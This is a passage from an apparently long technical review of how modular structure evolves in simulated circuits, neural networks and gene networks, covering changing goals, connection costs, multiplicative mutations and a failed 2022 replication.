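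For the 2005 goal, by contrast, a tidy circuit is as small as the tangled circuits that evolved. Each XOR takes four NAND gates and the AND takes two, so both kinds have 10 gates. Selection for small size therefore did not favor the tangled circuits, and they more likely evolved because there are more of them. The modular circuits had 11 gates because an OR takes three. When the OR goal no longer returns, the eleventh gate is unnecessary, and there are probably many more tangled ways to remove it than tidy ones.

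When goals alternate, the same harmful connections still appear, but a circuit that has them is more likely to need several mutations to adapt to the next goal. Modular circuits need only one or two, so they reach a high score first and leave more descendants. Selection therefore favours evolvability, the capacity to adapt quickly to a new task, but only indirectly, through the survival of lineages that adapted quickly to earlier switches.

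In the simulation, the goal switched every 20 generations. Modules took tens of generations to disappear under a fixed goal, so each switch came before much of the structure was lost. The review *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012) points out that modularity falls again if the goals stop changing. The mechanism could therefore explain modules in living things only if their environments kept recombining the same demands often enough to preserve the modules.

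Kashtan suggested in a doctoral thesis that natural environments change goals in this way, since organisms need different combinations of basic functions such as eating, moving and mating at different times. This is plausible, but the simulated circuits receive no signal indicating which goal applies, so they can adapt only by mutation. A lineage that regularly encounters both summer and winter could evolve the ability to sense the season and adjust its behaviour without further genetic change. The simulation is a better model of changes that organisms cannot sense, or that are too slow for one organism to experience both conditions.

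### Small neural networks with an artificial retina

In a second experiment, Kashtan and Alon used an evolutionary algorithm to choose the connections in neural networks of fewer than 20 neurons, as they had for the circuits. The input was a picture four pixels wide and two high, which they called a retina. Each half had four pixels, which could form 16 patterns, and eight of these counted as an object. One goal was to report whether both halves contained an object, and the other was to report whether at least one did.

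Normalised Q was 0.15 under the fixed goal and 0.35 under alternating goals. The modular networks had one group of neurons for each side of the picture and a small final part that combined the two groups' outputs. When the goal changed, only the final part had to change.

The neural network result is weaker evidence than the circuit result because normalised Q is lower, and in a network this small, adding or removing a few connections can change it noticeably. But the experiment mattered because it extended the idea from logic gates to neural networks, and the simple task made it easy for others to try.

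### Faster evolution towards harder goals

The circuits that evolved under alternating goals reached a perfect solution more than six times as fast as those under a fixed goal, even though the goal kept changing before they got there. Kashtan, Noor and Alon (2007) studied this speedup separately in *Varying environments can speed up evolution*. They measured how many generations an initially random population needed to achieve a goal, and defined the speedup as the time under a fixed goal divided by the time under changing goals.

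For logic circuits, the speedup S grew with the time T that the goal took when it was fixed, roughly as

S ∝ T^0.7,

with an uncertainty of about 0.1 in the exponent. Since the time under changing goals is T divided by S, it grows only as T^0.3. So if one goal takes ten times as long as another when both are fixed, it takes only about twice as long under modularly varying goals. If it takes 1,000 times as long when fixed, it takes about eight times as long when the goals vary. These figures describe a trend across small circuits, and nobody should rely on them for systems as complicated as a cell.

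Kashtan and colleagues' explanation is that a change of goal can move a population out of a dead end. For example, a circuit that always outputs 0 is right on 12 of the 16 inputs for the AND goal, and many small changes to it would lower its score. Under a fixed goal, a population can remain stuck on designs like this for a long time. When OR replaces AND, the same circuit is right on only four inputs, and almost any other design does better. The population has to move, and because the new goal needs the same comparisons as the old one, progress towards one is often progress towards the other.

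Goals that change at random can also get a population out of a dead end, but what it evolves for one goal may be of no use for the next. Their effect on the speed of evolution is less consistent. The 2012 review describes random changes as sometimes helpful, whereas the 2009 paper says that they rarely speed evolution and usually confuse it. In more recent simulations by Petak and colleagues, reported in AZoLifeSciences' *Environmental Fluctuations Can Help or Hinder Evolution* (2025), the choice of variable environment strongly affected how populations evolved, as did their history and starting point.

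Faster evolution and greater modularity are separate results. A population can escape dead ends without evolving modules, and knowing that a system evolved quickly does not help explain it. The 2005 experiments therefore matter more for explanation, and a failure to reproduce them would be serious.

### The replication attempt of 2022

In 2022 three researchers tried to repeat the retina experiment and failed. They hoped to find out what makes learned systems modular, partly because modular systems might be easier to interpret. They were working in the AI Safety Camp, a programme where small teams try out AI safety research, and their mentor was John Wentworth, who wrote *Evolution of Modularity*. CallumMcDougall (2022) collects the team's posts, written with Avery and Lucius Bushnaq, in *Selection Theorems*.

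The team evolved networks for the same retina task with the same two goals. The networks were not modular, whether the goal was fixed or alternating. The team also tried a wide range of mutation rates, population sizes and ways of choosing parents, and none produced modules.

The team did not replicate the experiment exactly. They used a simpler method than Kashtan and Alon's to choose which networks became parents, and made some other changes to the set-up. They argued that an effect as general as the 2005 paper suggested should not be sensitive to such small changes. This is a reasonable argument against a broad claim about biology, but it doesn't settle whether the original result was correct, because a real effect can depend on the details of an algorithm, especially in networks with so few neurons.

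The team also didn't test the logic circuits, choosing the neural networks because they were simpler to program and more relevant to machine learning. The circuits had shown the larger effect in 2005, with a normalised Q of 0.54. Kashtan still had the original code and was willing to share it, and the team invited others to try the circuit experiment. They planned a closer replication, but their later posts were about how to measure modularity and the mathematics of trained networks. No exact repeat of the retina experiment seems to have appeared since.

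Other attempts to get modules from changing goals have had mixed results. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2012), a study of connection costs that used the same retina task, found that changing goals increased modularity. *Does Training Lead to the Formation of Modules in Threshold Networks?* (Nicolay, Roli and Carletti, 2016) found no such effect in networks that controlled simulated robots.

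The robots moved around a grid of cells of different heights. One task was to reach the highest cell and stay there, and the other was to keep moving while avoiding dangerous zones. Each network had 43 neurons, including nine sensors for height and eight for danger. Following Kashtan and Alon's suggestion, Nicolay and colleagues alternated the tasks, switching every 100 generations because shorter periods had produced worse robots. In ten runs, the networks were no more modular than random ones with the same density of connections. A search for groups of neurons that were active together also found none that corresponded to a task.

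Nicolay and colleagues also built networks that were modular from the start by training a small network for each task and joining the two with a few extra neurons. When these networks evolved to do both tasks, their modularity fell as their performance rose. This agrees with what Kashtan and Alon saw when they evolved a modular circuit toward a fixed goal.

However, the alternating robot tasks are a poor test of modularly varying goals. Staying on a peak and constantly moving conflict, and neither task recombines the subtasks of the other. Kashtan and Alon had found no modules when successive goals shared no subtasks. The robot experiment is better evidence that alternation alone is not enough, so the retina networks are the more troubling failure.

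### Tangled designs that are good at switching

The AI Safety Camp team had expected modular networks to outcompete tangled ones because they should adapt faster when a goal changes. A tangled network might need new values for almost all of its weights, whereas a modular network needs new values only in the module responsible for the part of the task that changed, and searching a few weights is much faster than searching all of them.

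After the failed replication, they noticed a gap in this argument. A typical tangled network may adapt slowly, but if the same two goals alternate hundreds of times, selection can find unusual tangled networks that happen to switch between them very well.

For example, a network could compute both answers, "an object on both sides" and "an object on at least one side", using neurons that each mix information from the left and the right, with one last connection selecting which answer to report. This network can switch goals by changing very little, so alternating between the two goals would not select for separating left from right. But it could not adapt as easily if the goal became "an object on the left and none on the right", because its two answers show whether there are zero, one or two objects, but not which side a single object is on. A network with a module for each side would already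 have that information and would need to change only the final step.

On this view, modules help with new but related goals, while repeating the same switch many times may favour a specialised, tangled network. The team based this idea partly on the study of connection costs, in which modular networks adapted better than tangled ones to a single, unrepeated switch. They did not test it, and they acknowledged that their algorithm might simply have been unable to find the modular solutions. Measuring how quickly the tangled networks readapted after each switch could distinguish the two explanations, since fast recovery would suggest specialisation and slow recovery would suggest a failing search.

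The specialist explanation does not easily account for the logic circuits, which also alternated between just two goals but still evolved modules. A circuit of about 11 gates may be too small to compute two complete answers in parallel, but the retina networks were small as well.

Evidence also suggests that evolution under modularly varying goals produces more than skill at a single switch between goals. In *Facilitated Variation*, Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008) found that the systems evolved in their simulations could adapt quickly to new goals, provided that these combined the same subgoals as the old ones. Certain mutations made a large useful change in one module and had little effect on the others. We would expect this of modular designs, whereas a network specialised in one switch should not be able to adapt this way. The result strengthens the case for the original circuits but does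 not explain why the 2022 networks failed to become modular.

### Goals that never repeat

The team proposed a test that would prevent specialisation. The experimenter would draw from a large set of goals that all use the same subtasks, rather than alternate between two goals. Goals would never repeat, or would repeat too rarely for a network to adjust to any particular switch. If the specialist explanation is right, modular networks should then have an advantage. The team admitted that the search might fail altogether if the goals changed too unpredictably for any network to keep up.

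The retina task offers too few goals for this. Two yes-or-no answers can combine in only 16 ways, and six of those ignore at least one of the answers, which leaves ten. The team proposed another task, without this limit, for testing varying goals in modern neural networks. The network receives images of two handwritten digits, m and n, and has to calculate a × m + b × n. The experimenter would change the numbers a and b during training without giving the network their values. Every version requires recognising both digits, and the experimenter can make as many versions as needed.

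A test like this also needs a definition of a modular change of goal, which the 2005 paper does not give. The team proposed that a change is modular if one network does well on the old goal, another does well on the new goal, and the two have identical weights except inside a single module. For the circuits, that module would be the one that computes AND or OR.

A reader pointed out a flaw in this definition. Many networks have far more weights than they need. If a tenth of the weights is enough to solve either goal, one can put the solution into that tenth, call it a module, and leave the other weights unchanged. Any two goals would then meet the definition, however unrelated. The reader suggested discarding the irrelevant weights before applying the definition, and the team agreed this was promising, though it requires a way to decide which weights are irrelevant.

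Another reader tried a small version of the digit experiment, using gradient descent instead of an evolutionary algorithm. One set of networks learned to add the two digits. For the other set, a and b were random nonzero whole numbers between −8 and 8 that changed after every ten passes through the data. For the last ten passes, both were set to 1. The reader then replaced one digit in the picture and measured how much the network's activations changed. In a modular network, the activations of the neurons that handle the other digit should hardly change.

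The change in activations averaged about 0.68 in the networks trained on simple addition and 0.55 in those trained with varying goals, a reduction of about 20 per cent. The team had predicted a reduction, but this result comes from around four runs of each kind, and some networks with varying goals failed to learn the task. Each run also included only nine random choices of a and b. The reader was dissatisfied with the measure. The experiment did not include a comparison with two goals that alternated repeatedly, so it can't show whether avoiding repetition made the difference.

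## A mathematical model of changing goals

A simulation can show that changing goals produce modules without showing exactly why, and its result may depend on details of the algorithm. In 2009, Kashtan and colleagues avoided both problems with a model simple enough to solve by hand. Their model replaces the circuits of the 2005 simulations with a small table of numbers.

### One goal

The system turns a list of input numbers into a list of output numbers. In a cell, the inputs might be the amounts of different nutrients, and the outputs the activity of the genes that use them. With two inputs and two outputs, the system is a matrix with four entries:

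output 1 = a × (input 1) + b × (input 2)

output 2 = c × (input 1) + d × (input 2)

Each entry is the strength of one connection. The matrix is modular if b and c are zero, because each output then depends only on its own input.

A goal is an input together with the output it should produce. Apart from a constant, the fitness of a matrix is

F = −(squared error) − ε(a² + b² + c² + d²).

The second term is a connection cost. The number ε is small, so accuracy matters much more than cost. Kashtan and colleagues used squares because experiments on *E. coli* had found that the cost of making a protein rises in a similar way.

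Suppose the only goal is to turn (1, 1) into (1, 1). A matrix does this if a + b = 1 and c + d = 1. The identity matrix, with a = d = 1 and b = c = 0, qualifies and is modular. It costs 2ε. But a matrix with 1/2 in every entry is just as accurate and costs 4 × (1/2)² × ε, which is only ε. No accurate matrix is cheaper, since two numbers that add up to 1 have the smallest sum of squares when they are equal. (The exact optimum is 1/(2 + ε) in every entry, because a tiny error saves a little cost.)

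Under this goal, the best system is tangled. The two inputs are always equal, so the task doesn't determine which one an output should follow, and splitting the work between two weak connections incurs a smaller penalty than using one strong one.

### A second goal

A second goal, turning (1, −1) into itself, requires a − b = 1 and c − d = −1. Adding a + b = 1 to a − b = 1 gives 2a = 2, so a is 1 and b is 0. In the same way, c is 0 and d is 1. The identity is the only matrix that meets both goals.

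The connections to the first output can be plotted as a point, with a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical axis. The points that meet the first goal form a line that slopes down through (0, 1) and (1, 0), and those that meet the second form a line that slopes up through (0, −1) and (1, 0). The lines cross at right angles at (1, 0), the modular solution. If connections are kept as small as possible, neither goal alone leads to the crossing, because the point nearest the origin is (1/2, 1/2) on the first line and (1/2, −1/2) on the second.

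Suppose the system starts at (0, 0) and the goals alternate. Under the first goal, the point moves to (1/2, 1/2), the nearest place on that goal's line. Under the second, it moves to the nearest place on the other line, which is (1, 0). When the first goal returns, the point already satisfies it. Adapting to the first goal corrects the sum a + b and hardly affects the difference a − b, while adapting to the second corrects the difference and hardly affects the sum, so the system keeps what it gained from the previous goal as it adapts to the current one.

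### Why two goals are faster than one

Kashtan and colleagues assume that each entry changes at a rate proportional to the slope of the fitness function. Under the first goal, in suitable units of time, this gives

da/dt = −2(a + b − 1) − 2εa

db/dt = −2(a + b − 1) − 2εb.

Adding and subtracting the two equations separates the motion into two parts:

d(a + b)/dt = 4 − (4 + 2ε)(a + b)

d(a − b)/dt = −2ε(a − b).

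The sum settles at a rate of 4 + 2ε, so the system moves quickly onto the line. The difference shrinks at a rate of only 2ε, so the system slides slowly along the line towards the middle. If ε is 0.01, the sum covers half of its remaining distance every 0.17 units of time, while the difference halves every 35 units.

The second goal reverses the roles, so the difference settles quickly and the sum drifts slowly. If the goals alternate rapidly and get equal time, both quantities settle at a rate of 2 + 2ε, the average of the two rates. Covering half of the remaining distance then takes 0.34 units of time, about a hundredth of what the slow drift takes under one goal.

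A smaller ε makes the slide even slower but barely affects the time needed under alternating goals. The speedup is therefore proportional to the time needed under a fixed goal, whereas in the logic circuits it grew with roughly the 0.7 power of that time. The model matches the circuits only loosely, because a harder goal in the model is simply a smaller ε, and the model has nothing like the dead ends where the circuits got stuck.

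The slow slide also explains how modularity disappears. If the second goal stops appearing, a system at (1, 0) drifts to about (0.75, 0.25) in 35 units of time and eventually approaches (1/2, 1/2). Alternating the goals too slowly has a similar effect. If each turn lasts 50 units, a is about 0.68 and b is about 0.31 at the end of each of the first goal's turns.

The argument extends to larger systems. If there are N inputs and each goal specifies the right output for k input patterns, with k smaller than N, then the connections to each output have N − k slow directions under a single goal. Several goals together remove all the slow directions if they include N independent input patterns. In one example with three inputs, the best matrix for a fixed goal was non-modular and had a penalty of 3.7ε, while the modular matrix that evolved under changing goals had a penalty of 5ε.

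### Fast switching and joint training

When goals switch so quickly that the entries barely move during each turn, only the average pull matters. For the first output, the average squared error is

½[(a + b − 1)² + (a − b − 1)²] = (a − 1)² + b²,

which is smallest at (1, 0). Kashtan and colleagues prove the general result that, in the limit of very fast switching, changing goals are equivalent to a single problem that averages them. The goals don't need equal time. If ε is 0.01 and the second goal applies for only a tenth of the time, a settles at 0.97 and b at 0.02.

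In this model, modularity doesn't depend on goals changing over time, because a system optimized for both goals at once would end up with the same matrix. Jointly training a neural network on several tasks optimizes it for all of them at once, by reducing their average error. In statistical terms, each goal is a data point, and the second one rules out the tangled solution.

The model describes gradient training at least as directly as it describes evolution. Its equations are those of gradient descent, with very small steps, on a squared error plus the penalty λΣw², where λ = ε. Smooth hill-climbing only approximates mutation and selection in a population, although Kashtan and colleagues found similar results with evolutionary algorithms.

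Ordinary training on varied data provides all the benefits of changing goals only if a single solution suits all the goals and the search can reach it without getting stuck, and neither condition always holds.

In *Tuning environmental timescales to evolve and maintain generalists*, Sachdeva, Husain and colleagues (2019) simulated antibodies evolving against two variants of a virus. Some possible antibodies could bind both variants, but in some simulations, populations that bound only one had to pass through worse antibodies to reach them. Switching between the variants very fast again had the same effect as averaging them, and populations stayed stuck near their starting points. At an intermediate speed, each switch moved the population to different antibodies until it found one that worked against both variants. In a version based on antibody sequences from an HIV patient, populations evolved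 such antibodies when the variants alternated but not when they were presented together.

Averaging can also produce a compromise that meets no goal. Kouvaris, Clune and colleagues (2017), in *How evolution learns to generalise*, evolved a non-linear gene network towards three target patterns in turn, each built from the same parts. When the target changed every two generations, the network produced one pattern that matched none of the three but combined their most common features. When the target changed every 40,000 generations, the network could produce all three targets and three new combinations of the same parts.

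The AND and OR goals of the 2005 circuits conflict in this way because they require different outputs for the same input. A single matrix trained on two such tasks would settle halfway between them. In *Flexible task abstractions emerge in linear networks with fast and bounded units*, Sandbrink, Bauer and colleagues (2024) gave a network two matrices, each multiplied by an adjustable gate, and trained everything by gradient descent on two conflicting tasks in alternating blocks. When the gates learned faster than the matrices, each matrix specialised in one task, and the network switched tasks by changing its gates. For the same total amount of training, longer blocks produced more specialisation, the opposite of what we would expect if averaging were enough. Having two separate matrices made specialisation easier, but Sandbrink and colleagues also found it in a two-layer linear network without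 this separation, provided that the second layer learned faster than the first and had a suitable penalty.

The timing of goals can affect gradient training even when one solution suits them all. In *Dynamical Batching*, Ratier-Werbin, Lozano and Ruiz-García (2026) trained a network with 50 hidden neurons to sort points on a spiral into three classes. With equal numbers from each class in every batch, the network classified 59 per cent of new points correctly. When the batches emphasised each class in turn, it reached 95 per cent. The changes from one emphasis to the next were concentrated in 19 per cent of the weights, while the ordinary fluctuations of training with equal batches were concentrated in 32 per cent. But these weights did not form a separate module for each class, so the experiment is better evidence about timing than about modularity.

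### The form of the penalty

Under a single goal, the tangled matrix has the lower cost because the cost uses squares. Kashtan and colleagues report similar conclusions for other costs, including absolute values, but the result for the two-by-two case with one goal depends on which cost is used. The comparison below, which is a new calculation and not from their paper, gives the cost, in units of ε, of two matrices that both turn (1, 1) into (1, 1).

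| Cost of an entry | Every entry 1/2 | Identity matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Its square | 1 | 2 |
| Its absolute value | 2 | 2 |
| The square root of its absolute value | 2.83 | 2 |
| 1 if it is not zero | 4 | 2 |

If the penalty on each entry is its absolute value raised to the power p, the total penalty is 4 × (1/2)ᵖ for the first matrix and always 2 for the second, the identity. The first matrix therefore has the lower penalty when p = 2, the two are tied when p = 1, and the identity has the lower penalty when p is below 1. Under one goal, a modular system gradually loses its modularity when p = 2. When p = 1 the penalty doesn't push it either way, and when p is below 1 the penalty keeps it modular.

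The first two rows agree with a result from Zou and Hastie (2005), in *Regularization and variable selection via the elastic net*. They proved that when two inputs are identical, as they are here because both are always 1, any strictly convex penalty, such as the sum of squared weights, gives them equal weights. They also proved that when the penalty is the sum of absolute weights, every way of splitting the same total weight between the two inputs is equally good.

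A low exponent guarantees few connections, but that doesn't necessarily make the system modular. Each output ends up following one input, but the goal doesn't determine which. Four matrices tie for the lowest penalty: the identity, one that swaps the inputs, and two in which both outputs follow the same input. Which one the system reaches depends on the starting point.

If the goal is to turn (2, 1) into (2, 1), the identity is no longer among the solutions with the smallest penalty. Both outputs should then depend only on the first input, with a = 1 and c = 1/2, because a larger input needs a weaker connection to produce the same output. This holds whether the penalty uses absolute values or exponents below 1. The penalty can remove connections, but the system needs a second goal to determine which ones it should keep.

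Kouvaris and colleagues evolved gene networks toward a target that changed among three patterns from a family of eight. With a cost based on absolute values, the evolved networks could produce all eight patterns. A cost based on squares gave only a modest improvement over no cost.

Some kinds of mutation can act like a penalty. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, simulated evolution towards the same line, a + b = 1, with no connection cost. When mutations added random amounts to the entries, populations spread out along the line. When mutations multiplied the entries by random factors, populations gathered near (1, 0) and (0, 1), because an entry close to zero then changes only slightly and tends to stay there. Friedlander and colleagues argue that multiplication is more realistic for many biological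 quantities, such as how strongly a protein binds to DNA. Ordinary gradient descent doesn't multiply entries in this way, so here the hill-climbing model fits training better than it fits evolution.

### Conditions on the goals and the system

The goals must jointly determine a solution, and that solution must be modular. Suppose the second goal is to turn (1, −1) into (0.2, −0.2). A modular matrix can meet either goal alone, but only the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) meets both. This matrix is not modular, yet the system reaches it as fast as it reached the identity. Having enough independent goals therefore makes the system fast, but it reaches a modular solution only if the goals share one.

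In larger systems, two goals chosen at random usually have no common solution. Their solution lines pass each other without meeting, so the system moves back and forth near the point where they come closest and does badly at both. Kashtan and colleagues also tried goals whose modular solutions differed slightly. The system stayed modular and made a small adjustment after each switch. This is more like the 2005 circuits, which had to alter one module whenever the goal changed.

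The model defines modules as blocks of inputs and outputs, so describing the same system in different variables can give different modules. For example, the matrix with 1/2 in every entry is modular when described in sums and differences, because it passes on the sum unchanged and discards the difference. A penalty on the sum of squared entries can't favour either description, because rotating the axes leaves that sum the same.

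The model also has only one layer of connections, so a modular relation between inputs and outputs requires modular connections. Friedlander and colleagues point out that this is no longer true with two layers, because two matrices applied in sequence act as the identity whenever one is the inverse of the other, even if neither is modular. For example, let both layers be the matrix with rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), divided by √2. Each output of the pair then depends only on the corresponding input, although every connection in both layers is nonzero.

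A squared cost doesn't distinguish the two tangled layers from two identity matrices in this case, because the squares of the entries add up to 4 for both pairs. The absolute values add up to about 5.7 for the tangled layers and 4 for the identity matrices, so a cost based on them favors the identity matrices. So even when the goals fully determine what a two-layer system should do, they may not determine its internal structure, and the form of the connection cost can decide whether that structure is modular.

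## Other causes of modularity in simulated evolution

Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson tested whether a connection cost can produce modules in evolving neural networks whose goal never changes. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, they argue that modules evolve because they need little wiring, and that quick adaptation to new goals is a by-product. Other researchers have obtained modules by methods that also don't need modularly varying goals: changing how mutations work, requiring one network to produce several patterns of gene activity, or letting organisms exchange genetic material.

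### A cost on connections

Clune and colleagues used the retina task from 2005, in which a network reports whether both halves of an eight-pixel picture contain an object. They compared two treatments, running each 50 times with populations of 1,000 networks. In one, selection depended only on performance, the share of the 256 possible pictures that a network classified correctly. In the other, selection also favoured a low connection cost, but only a quarter of the time, so performance mattered more. The cost was the sum of the squared lengths of the connections, with the neurons positioned to make this sum as small as possible.

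The first three rows below describe the networks after 25,000 generations. The last two come from a separate test, in which networks that had solved one goal perfectly had to adapt to another.

| | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Median share of pictures classified correctly | 98% | 100% |
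| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

These Q values are not normalised, and the networks that evolved with a cost had fewer connections, which by itself tends to raise Q. Espinosa-Soto (2018), in *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, measured this effect in random networks of ten nodes. The average Q was 0.28 with 20 connections and 0.14 with 50.

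The separation of left from right is therefore better evidence. If each of the eight inputs fell into one of two groups at random, the left and right inputs would end up in separate groups once in 128 cases. In 39 per cent of the runs with a cost, the network also had one neuron that gave the correct answer for the left side and another for the right side, which never happened in the runs without a cost.

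The left inputs lay next to one another, so a penalty on length might have grouped them for that reason alone. But when Clune and colleagues shuffled the positions of the inputs, Q was still 0.35. A cost based on the number of connections, regardless of length, gave similar results.

Modularity may not be the only reason the networks that evolved with a cost adapted faster. They had fewer weights to adjust, and the cost still applied after the switch.

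To see why selection for performance alone did not find modular networks, Clune and colleagues searched for the best-performing network at each combination of cost and modularity. They found networks that performed perfectly at almost every combination, including many with high cost and low modularity. Selection for performance alone does not favour any of these perfect networks over the others. Below a cost of about 125, however, perfect networks with lower costs tend to be more modular, so selection for low cost leads towards modularity.

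The retina networks had a fixed goal, but they had to handle every combination of left and right patterns. In the one-goal matrix model, by contrast, the two inputs were always equal, so the tangled solution was penalized less.

Making connections easier to lose did not have the same effect. In another set of runs without a connection cost, mutations removed connections up to ten times as often as they added them, but the networks neither lost connections overall nor became modular.

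A connection cost also raised Q on a task with no separate subtasks, in which the network had to report whether any four pixels were black, though Q remained lower than on the retina task. Some of the increase may simply reflect the smaller number of connections. A researcher who tried to identify the subtask performed by each of these clusters would be looking for subtasks that don't exist.

On two tasks built from XOR functions, networks evolved with a connection cost developed a separate module for each subtask in nearly every run, while networks evolved without one almost never did. *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* reports that a connection cost also made networks more modular and more hierarchical on three other logic tasks.

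Clune and colleagues also alternated the two retina goals without a connection cost. At the most favourable switching speeds, the networks became about as modular as those that evolved with a cost and a fixed goal. This supports the 2005 retina result that the AI Safety Camp team could not reproduce. But when the goals changed slowly, the effect weakened, and the networks with a cost were significantly more modular. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* likewise describes the effect as limited to certain switching frequencies and absent in some types of network. Differences in switching frequency and network type may explain some of the conflicting results.

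### Do connections cost anything inside a cell?

Connections in a brain clearly have a cost, because nerve fibres take up space and use energy. Several studies suggest that the total length of the brain's wiring is close to the minimum. In a cell, one gene usually regulates another through a protein that binds to a short stretch of DNA, so no wire links the two genes. Clune and colleagues suggest that connections in a cell could still have costs, because binding sites take time and material to copy, there is limited room for them near a gene, and extra steps in a signalling pathway can delay a response. They left it to future work to find out whether these costs matter.

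A single binding site probably uses too little energy for natural selection to act on. Schavemaker and Lynch (2025), in *Bioenergetics and the Evolution of Cellular Traits*, compare the fraction of a cell's energy budget that a trait uses with a threshold of one divided by the effective population size. The energy used by a duplicate of a whole gene exceeds this threshold in yeast and the bacterium *E. coli*, but for many genes in the worm *C. elegans* and the plant *Arabidopsis* it does not.

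A binding site takes much less energy than a gene. Schavemaker and Lynch's formula implies that building a yeast cell of 40 cubic micrometres takes about 10¹² molecules of ATP, the cell's main energy carrier. Copying a binding site of ten DNA letters takes perhaps 3,000. Selection could act on such a small fraction only in a population with an effective size of several hundred million. The cell would use more energy if it also had to make more of the protein that binds there. In yeast, selection can act on a change of a little over 2 per cent in the amount of protein a typical gene produces.

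Errors may burden cells more than energy use does. Friedlander, Prizak and colleagues (2016), in *Intrinsic limits to gene regulation by global crosstalk*, calculated how often regulatory proteins would bind to the wrong sites and leave genes in the wrong state. They found this to be a serious problem for animals and other organisms whose regulatory proteins are not very specific. Such errors favor limits on the size of regulatory networks, but they may not increase with each added connection as the simulated penalty does.

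In the simulated gene networks of *How to fit in*, a moderate cost helped cells respond well to conditions they had not met before, but a very high cost made the networks too simple to compute anything, and the benefit disappeared.

### Mutations that multiply

In two-number simulations by Friedlander and colleagues, mutations that multiply the strength of a connection led to sparse solutions without any penalty for connections. The researchers also evolved pairs of matrices, A and B, whose product had to equal a goal matrix G. One matrix represents the effect of outside signals on regulatory proteins, and the other represents the effect of those proteins on genes.

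When G was the identity matrix, each signal was supposed to affect only its own gene. Pairs of tangled matrices can do this, as the earlier two-layer example showed. With mutations that added random amounts, the populations found accurate solutions, but both matrices were tangled. When mutations multiplied by random factors instead, both matrices became diagonal, apart from the order of the rows and columns, so each signal had a separate route to its gene.

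The reason is the same as with two numbers. Selection keeps the product AB close to G while the individual entries drift, and entries that come close to zero tend to stay there when mutations multiply them. Multiplying an entry of 0.01 by 1.3 gives only 0.013, whereas adding 0.3 gives 0.31.

Multiplicative mutations can also weaken connections on average. If a mutation is equally likely to multiply a connection's strength by 0.5 or by 1.5, one mutation of each kind leaves 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 of the original strength. Friedlander and colleagues found that the matrices still became sparse and modular when they balanced increases and decreases, so this bias is not essential.

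Multiplication alone leads to sparseness, but modules appear only if the goal is also modular. When G was a three-by-three matrix with no zeros, six of the 18 entries in A and B fell almost to zero, the most that can do so without loss of accuracy, but the remaining entries did not form separate blocks. Some goals in real cells seem to be modular. In *E. coli*, for example, lactose switches on one set of genes and DNA damage switches on another, with little interaction between them.

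There is a physical reason to expect mutations to multiply the strength with which a protein binds to DNA. This strength depends exponentially on the binding energy, and separate mutations add to that energy roughly independently. If a mutation changes the energy from E to E + Δ, it multiplies the original strength, exp(−E/kT), by exp(−Δ/kT), where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature.

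This reasoning applies to a binding site that already exists. The main weakness of the model is that multiplication can't create a connection where the strength is exactly zero. Real mutations sometimes turn an unrelated stretch of DNA into a new binding site. If this happened often enough, new connections between modules could appear faster than existing ones faded.

The result also depends on how strict selection is. The populations sometimes had to become less modular temporarily to reach a better solution, and very strict selection prevented this. Mutations that add to connection strengths instead of multiplying them can also produce sparse networks if the model forbids negative strengths, but real gene networks need inhibition as well as activation. Friedlander and colleagues could not think of a biological experiment to compare the two kinds of mutation, because mutations in cells are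 inherently multiplicative.

### One network with several patterns of activity

A gene network in an animal has to do different things in different cells, and this may be enough to produce modules. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner (2010), in *Specialization Can Drive the Evolution of Modularity*, simulated networks of ten genes, each either on (+1) or off (−1). At each step, a gene switches on if the summed states of the genes that activate it exceed the summed states of those that repress it, and otherwise it switches off. A pattern of activity is stable if the network keeps reproducing it.

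In the simulations, 200 populations of gene networks evolved for 500 generations to produce one stable pattern of gene states. For another 1,500 generations, each network had to produce that pattern from some starting states and a second pattern from others. Five genes had the same state in both patterns and five had opposite states. Modularity increased in most populations, and the modules tended to match the two groups of genes. In one example, normalised Q rose from −0.1 to 0.7. The increase lasted for at least 10,000 generations in longer runs, and adding a third pattern raised modularity further.

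The two groups separate because both patterns are stable only if each gene receives more support from its own group than interference from the other. For any gene, let w be the total input from its own group and c the total input from the other group, each counted as positive if it supports the gene's state in the first pattern. That pattern is stable if w + c is positive for every gene. In the second pattern one group reverses, so input from the other group has the opposite effect, and w − c must also be positive. Both conditions hold only if w is larger than the absolute value of c, which still allows some connections between the groups.

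The same reasoning explains why the networks did not become modular when all ten genes had opposite states in the two patterns, although they learned both. Reversing every gene reverses every total, so a network that holds one pattern also holds its mirror image, apart from ties, and needs no new structure for the second pattern.

This symmetry also weakens another of their findings. After evolving three patterns, the networks acquired a fourth much faster if it combined existing states of the two groups than if it was random. Espinosa-Soto and Wagner take this as evidence that modules help evolution reuse old parts. But if each group has two states, which are mirror images of each other, there are only four combinations, and the fourth is always the mirror image of one of the first three. The networks may therefore have needed almost no further evolution to produce it. The main result does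 not depend on the symmetry, because Espinosa-Soto also found that modularity increased in a version of the model without it.

The model's assumption about organisms is plausible. Related cell types usually share the activity of some genes and differ in others. Brown fat cells, for instance, share some patterns of gene activity with white fat cells and others with muscle cells. The model does not require a changing environment, but it can also fit organisms that face one. Yeast, unlike the logic circuits of 2005, can switch on different genes in different surroundings without a mutation.

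A more serious objection is that the simulation's starting states already specify most of the target pattern. Each is a copy of the target in which every gene has a 15 per cent chance of being wrong, so on average eight or nine of the ten genes are correct and the network only has to complete the pattern. A network that had to produce the pattern from a few chemical signals might need more connections between its groups. The gap genes of the fruit fly form a real network that behaves differently in different parts of the body without having structural modules, although with only four genes it has little room for them.

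### Exchanging segments in a changing environment

Bacteria pass genes to one another, and sexual reproduction mixes the genes of two parents. In *Spontaneous Emergence of Modularity in a Model of Evolving Individuals*, Sun and Deem (2007) suggested that modules evolve because they make such exchanges more useful. They objected that modularly varying goals require an environment that is already somewhat modular. In their own model, the environment changes at random.

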